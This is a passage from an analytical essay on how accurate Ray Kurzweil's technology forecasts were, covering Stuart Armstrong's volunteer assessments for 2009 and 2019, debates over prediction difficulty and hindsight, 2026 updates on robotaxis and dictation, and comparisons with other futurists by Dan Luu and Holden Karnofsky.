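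Another reader thought chance was the wrong comparison, because randomly generated predictions would be absurd and anybody who knows that the Earth will stay in its orbit could beat them. This reader preferred to ask whether Kurzweil's predictions were better than the reader's own would have been, and thought they probably were. Someone asked how the reader could know that without having tried.

One commenter suggested an experiment in which Kurzweil would make predictions for 2023 and non-experts would say which ones they believed. Another had read the 1999 book in high school, remembered noting agreement or disagreement in the margins, and promised to look for the copy. Those notes would be evidence of what a reader believed before the outcomes were known, though from only one person.

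Agreeing with a prediction is also easier than thinking of it. Kurzweil's prediction of networked computers in jewellery was wrong but unusual, whereas many people in the late 1990s were already talking about nanotechnology. One reader jokingly proposed measuring a prediction's difficulty by the number of bits needed to describe it. Armstrong replied that a forecast of rain in Oxford at some point this year takes many bits to describe, but that he would hesitate to call it impressive.

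If an accuracy rate doesn't account for difficulty, a forecaster can raise it by adding safe predictions, even if most of the surprising ones fail. The commenter who made this point added that many of Kurzweil's predictions are correlated. For example, a forecaster can present the growth of computing power as one prediction, or as separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and the speed of programs. The correlation is imperfect, since the speed of single processors fell behind that of supercomputers, but many of the 172 statements are far from independent.

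As in the ten-paragraph trial, that makes the score less informative. If *n* statements have an average correlation of *r*, their average tells us about as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent statements. With 172 statements and a correlation of just 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result is 18.

### China and the problem of hindsight

The longest argument about how hard a prediction was to make concerned the statement that China "has also emerged as a powerful economic player". An assessor had called it impressive. Another reader found it obvious, because China was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999, was growing the fastest of the seven, and could keep growing for years by adopting technology that richer countries already used.

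An opponent replied that this was hindsight bias. China might have stagnated as Japan did after 1989, or stayed at a middling income like many other countries, and people had once praised Japan's planners just as confidently. The opponent challenged the sceptic to bet a thousand dollars that Chinese growth would exceed 5% a year for the next decade, if it was so easy to foresee. The sceptic expected China to become the world's largest economy in that time but would not bet on the growth rate.

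The sceptic then challenged the opponent to forecast China's economy in 2009 using only data from before 1999. The opponent called this worthless, because nobody can forget what has happened since. Many old web pages have disappeared, and commentators who were wrong about China don't cite their mistakes.

Kurzweil also wrote that China's rise "was not so clear" in the 1990s. Refusing the bet suggests that the growth looked more certain afterwards than it had before. But Kurzweil predicted only a "powerful economic player", not growth of 8 to 10% a year. A country that already had the seventh-largest economy could arguably have met that description even after a fairly disappointing decade. The prediction was therefore probably easier to get right than its defenders thought, even if the boom was hard to foresee.

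A reader dismissed another prediction as obvious: that people in 2009 would not yet consider nanoengineering a practical technology. Armstrong questioned whether it had been so easy to make. He shared an office with Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular machines, and had the impression that people in 1999 expected something huge from the field. The reader replied that enthusiasts did, but professional chemists did not. So whether this counts as a good prediction depends on whose expectations in 1999 we compare it with.

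One of the assessors concluded that the percentage should be compared only with the score Kurzweil gave himself, and that using it to decide whether to trust him more than other forecasters would misuse the data. This seems right. Both scores cover the same chapter, so easy predictions raise both, and comparing them doesn't require knowing how many predictions would have come true by chance. Comparing Kurzweil with another forecaster would require adjusting for how difficult each one's predictions were.

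### Trusting the model more than the man

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless went further in 2014, calling 42% impressive. They admitted that this depends on how specific and unobvious the predictions were, which is very hard to judge in hindsight. In their subjective view, many were quite specific and some had failed for that reason. Their example was the prediction that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the Internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain.

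They also thought Kurzweil's self-assessment showed that he did not make good use of feedback, so they advised readers to pay more attention to his model than to his judgement. They noted that experts are often better at building models than at making predictions themselves.

The model they had in mind is narrower than Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he also applies to the evolution of life and the whole history of technology. They tested the broader law by imagining different histories. A meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, or a second, worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. If any of these was possible, no general law fixes the pace of change, so they concluded that Kurzweil's law was almost certainly wrong. The growth of computing power passed the same test,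 because they could think of few ways it would not have been exponential as long as technological civilisation survived the past fifty years.

Their advice to trust the model is sensible, but the 42% gives it only weak support. Most of the chapter describes what people would do with computers, and Armstrong and colleagues wrote that such forecasts depend heavily on Kurzweil's judgement. To test the model, they would have had to score the statements about price and capacity separately from the rest. A reader who had graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2010 recalled that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. That is some evidence against trusting the model, although a forecast about new kinds of hardware, such as computers in earrings, can fail while computing power still gets cheaper on schedule.

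## The 2020 repeat and later checks of futurists

Kurzweil's 1999 book also has a chapter set in 2019, and after that year ended, Armstrong recruited volunteers to assess it. He reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). He split the chapter into 105 statements. Of the 46 people who signed up with a valid email address, 34 returned assessments, including 24 who assessed every statement. They made 3,078 assessments in total, or about 29 per statement, compared with three in the first test.

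Armstrong asked readers to guess the result before they looked. One did so by taking the 2009 distribution and tilting it towards "false". The table sets that guess beside the actual shares, which also appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Verdict | Share of assessments | The reader's guess |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12% | 15–20% |
| Weakly true | 12% | 8–12% |
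| Cannot decide | 10% | 8–12% |
| Weakly false | 15% | 20–25% |
| False | 52% | 35–45% |

The marks fell further than even a reader who expected a decline had predicted. Plain "false" verdicts rose from 32% in the first test to 52%, and plain "true" verdicts fell from 27% to 12%. The three middle ratings hardly changed.

Armstrong also shortened the instructions. Volunteers still assessed the statements in a random order and ignored how trivial each one was, but he no longer asked whether someone who believed a statement in 1999 could have profited from it. He told them to use their own intuition for vague words. Where a statement made little sense alone, he included the preceding text in square brackets.

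The biggest change was that Armstrong dropped the grace period and told the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the pandemic that had just begun. One reader pointed out that two predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, had gone from false to true within months. The old rule allowed two extra years, so Kurzweil would have earned credit for both because of the pandemic.

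### Where the assessors agreed

With so many verdicts per statement, Armstrong could now measure how much the assessors agreed. He scored each verdict from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false" and calculated each statement's standard deviation, which shows how far the scores typically lie from their average. It is 0 if everyone agrees, 1.4 if all five verdicts are equally common, and 2 if half the assessors choose "true" and half "false". The average over the 105 statements was 0.97, about the same as for an even split between "cannot decide" and "false".

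The assessors agreed perfectly on five statements, marking all of them false. All five concern virtual presence. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through the eyes, and that people wouldn't always be able to tell whether someone was physically in the room. He also predicted that an "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available and fully convincing, and that people would often prefer it for sex even when their partner was nearby. A reader had bet that at least one volunteer would misremember the scale and use 5 for "true", but that would almost certainly have prevented the unanimous verdicts.

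The statement with the best average mark, 1.3, was that the human underclass "continues as an issue". Armstrong argued that this was not trivial, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. The second-best, at 1.4, was that people use nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases record almost everything they do and privacy remains a political issue. He thought this second prediction deserved real credit.

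The assessors disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the claim that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". They could easily have had different students in mind. The next widest disagreement, at 1.6, was over the claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks. Armstrong considered this claim simply false.

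More than 46% chose "cannot decide" for the statement that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. One reader objected that this was not a prediction, since anatomists had described separate brain regions in antiquity. Armstrong replied that he had included everything Kurzweil phrased as a prediction, without judging whether it was trivial.

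The first test left open whether Kurzweil's wording or his marking was the main problem. For the 2019 chapter, vague wording can't be the whole explanation, because the assessors understood the worst statements in the same way. But the average of 0.97 somewhat overstates their consistency. When a prediction has obviously failed, almost everybody picks "false", so the spread is small even if they would have read the same words differently in a closer case.

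### Late or wrong?

Kurzweil's defenders respond to such results by saying that he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2020, some people thought that his chapter on 2009 was mostly true of 2019. A reader asked Armstrong whether anyone had established this, and offered to put the old statements through the same marking process. Armstrong's evidence was a discussion on the Future Timeline forum called "Kurzweil's 2009 is our 2019", which fell far short of a second round of marking.

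Even a proper round of marks for the 2009 predictions could not have shown whether everything Kurzweil predicts arrives ten years late or takes twice as long as he expects. Counting from 1999, his 2009 predictions would come true in 2019 in either case, but his 2019 predictions would come true in 2029 if they were ten years late and in 2039 if they took twice as long. One reader gave the first possibility a probability of 15% and the second 25%, which leaves 60% for neither. Armstrong suggested marking the 2019 predictions again in both 2029 and 2039, though he expected no consistent pattern, just some predictions that were right, some premature and some wrong.

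He also noticed that most of the statements are "once true, always true". A score based on such statements will rise with time for almost any forecaster, as long as technology keeps advancing. A better score in 2029 would support Kurzweil only if his score rose more than other forecasters' scores did over the same ten years.

Scattered evidence fits Armstrong's expectation of a mixture. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought that real-time captions and translation apps had become usable only in the previous few years, and that carbon nanotube chips were still not expected soon. The engineer Dan Luu, who graded Kurzweil in 2022, was less impressed by the translation. Luu thought that machines that help blind people read and navigate had arrived after the deadline, and that intelligent call-screening systems arguably had too. Robotic legs for paraplegics were still not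 in meaningful use, and cables were nowhere near disappearing.

### Driving and dictation in 2026

Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads where cars would communicate with sensors along the route, starting with long-distance travel. For 2019 he predicted that computers would do most of the driving and that people would not be allowed to drive on highways unassisted.

Driverless cars have developed in almost the opposite way to Kurzweil's prediction. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that Waymo, by its own count, was providing more than half a million rides a week on ordinary city streets, using driving equipment in the car. Kurzweil expected unassisted human drivers to be banned from freeways, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from them on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get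 around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year.

Kurzweil's statement that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, would still be false today, while the one that local roads are conventional would still be true. A looser version of the first, that driverless cars are in use, is now at least weakly true, and Kurzweil deserves some credit for it. He also expected automated driving to make accidents rare. Waymo's figures, from more than 270 million miles, show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned Sataua that the software changes too often for firm conclusions.

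Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would produce most text by speaking. For years speech recognition wasn't good enough for that, but now it is. According to *语音输入崛起* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, one current transcription model gets only about 2.5% of words wrong. People type perhaps 40 to 60 words a minute and speak 130 to 150. The dictation app Wispr Flow has had over 2.5 million downloads and is in use at 270 of the Fortune 500 companies. Ghoshal (2026), in *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer*, pictured an open-plan office without the sound of keyboards.

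None of this shows that people dictate most text. Download counts don't measure how much people write with an app, and 2.5 million is tiny compared with the number of people who type. Colleagues can overhear a dictated message, and many people are embarrassed to talk to a computer in public. In *Gen Alpha won’t write emails when they join the workforce in 2030*, Royle reported a forecast by researchers at the London School of Economics that voice notes will make the keyboard practically obsolete by 2030. Even that wouldn't quite be what Kurzweil described, because a voice note is a recording and need not become text. His prediction remains false after 17 extra years, though it looks much less foolish than it did in 2012.

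Even if dictation eventually prevails, Rennie's warning about businesses that relied on Kurzweil's dates would still apply, and a delay is expensive even for an investor who can wait. At an illustrative interest rate of 7%, $100 that arrives in 2009 is worth about $51 in 1999, but $100 that arrives in 2026 is worth about $16. For someone deciding where to put sensors, the road prediction would have been worse than late, because it named the wrong equipment on the wrong roads.

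A reader of the 2020 results suggested that dates are hard to get right because it is easier to foresee what will be technically possible than what people will choose. For about ten years before the pandemic, most meetings could have taken place online, but people preferred to meet in person.

### Luu's strict marking

Two people compared Kurzweil with other futurists in 2022 and reached very different conclusions. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the subjects personally. For Kurzweil, Luu used Wikipedia's list of his predictions as it stood when Diamandis cited it to support the 86% figure. The list covers several decades, but most of its items are about 2019.

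Luu judged each prediction by its literal wording and left out those too vague or too hard to check. Four of the remaining 59 were correct, or 7%. Counting three doubtful cases as correct makes it 7 of 62. If a prediction joined several things with "and", all of them had to be true. Kurzweil's prediction of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books failed because only the book-sized ones existed. The literal reading sometimes helped Kurzweil too. Luu accepted that people could talk to their computers in 2009, although this worked badly and was far from what Kurzweil had in mind.

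The other futurists on the list did no better, or only slightly better. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others made predictions too vague to score. By contrast, the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets. Luu chose these two from memory because they had good records, and admitted that this could bias the comparison. Caplan also tends to bet against other people's bold claims, which is much less risky than making them.

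Luu blamed Kurzweil's failures on a habit of rounding up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu put the actual rate at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. When a forecaster assumes that growth will accelerate, a small exaggeration at the start leads to a large error later.

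### Karnofsky's science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had an interest in finding that long-range forecasts can work. He asked the research group Arb to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining fiction rather than for accurate predictions.

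Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction, extracted the predictions, and sorted them into three groups: correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or near miss. The hit rate excludes the third group. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (everyone already knew it) to 5 (no trend behind it). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

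| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

The difficulty ratings improve on the Kurzweil tests because a success rate alone doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Heinlein's 32% success rate, for example, includes the prediction that nobody would travel in time. Asimov, by contrast, made a more specific prediction in 1964, that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and a crewed expedition would be in preparation. Still, Arb's raters had to guess decades later what had been obvious at the time, so hindsight bias could affect the ratings. Most of the predictions also had no date. Arb gave these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions,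 which makes it hard to say whether any of them came true late.

Luu objected that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb had given credit for some passages that only said something "may well" happen. Counting the whole middle group as wrong lowers the three rates to 35%, 40% and 28%, but all three writers still score well above the futurists on Luu's list.

Karnofsky also cited a 2002 study that rated about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* as accurate. He concluded that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and present them with too much confidence. He mentioned two other studies that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but he had read only their abstracts. These results vary so much that it's hard to say what a normal score is.

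### Why the Kurzweil scores differ

Karnofsky used Armstrong's totals rather than grading Kurzweil's predictions himself. He compared the number of verdicts on the true side with the number on the false side. The two were about equal for 2009, but for 2019 verdicts on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. He called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine".

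Luu thought Armstrong's totals should hardly be used for anything. They don't show how many statements were true, because a 12% share of "true" verdicts could come from a few statements that everyone accepted or from many that a few people accepted. Luu instead averaged the verdicts for each statement and rounded to the nearest rating. Of the 105 statements, 3 came out as "true" and 32 as "false".

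That criticism is right about what the 12% means, but Luu's alternative, averaging the ratings, is also biased. An average rounds to "true" only if the assessors are close to unanimous. If 85% of them mark a statement true and 15% mark it false, the average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". The same effect reduces the share of plainly false statements from 52% to 30%. Luu also mentioned using the median, which would count the statement with 85% agreement as true.

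Luu also complained that the assessors had skipped statements at will, which would distort the totals. In the 2020 test, only four of the 34 assessors skipped any, and removing those four left the results unchanged to two significant figures. The objection is stronger for the first test, where most assessors marked only part of the list. Finally, Luu complained that online crowds, including LessWrong's, often endorse things that are plainly wrong. That is a fair reason to check their verdicts, though Luu's own score depends on a single grader.

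Luu's score of 7% is closer to the 2020 result than it looks. Luu's list is mostly about 2019 and Luu gave no partial credit, so the 7% should be compared with the 12% of predictions rated simply "true" in 2020, not the 24% that includes "weakly true". On a list of 59 predictions, the difference between 7% and 12% is three verdicts. Kurzweil's 86% is for the easier chapter and comes from his own, more generous marking.

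Luu's marking doesn't test Kurzweil's model of computing power any better than Armstrong's did. Luu excluded the predictions about calculations per second as undefined, because a raw count of operations is a poor measure of what a computer can do.

A forecaster can prevent some of these disputes by setting the terms in advance. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attached dates to a set of technology predictions and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) is the second of these reviews. The dates make it much harder to call a late prediction essentially correct, and the yearly reviews provide the regular feedback that Armstrong thought experts lacked, although Brooks, like Kurzweil, grades his own predictions.
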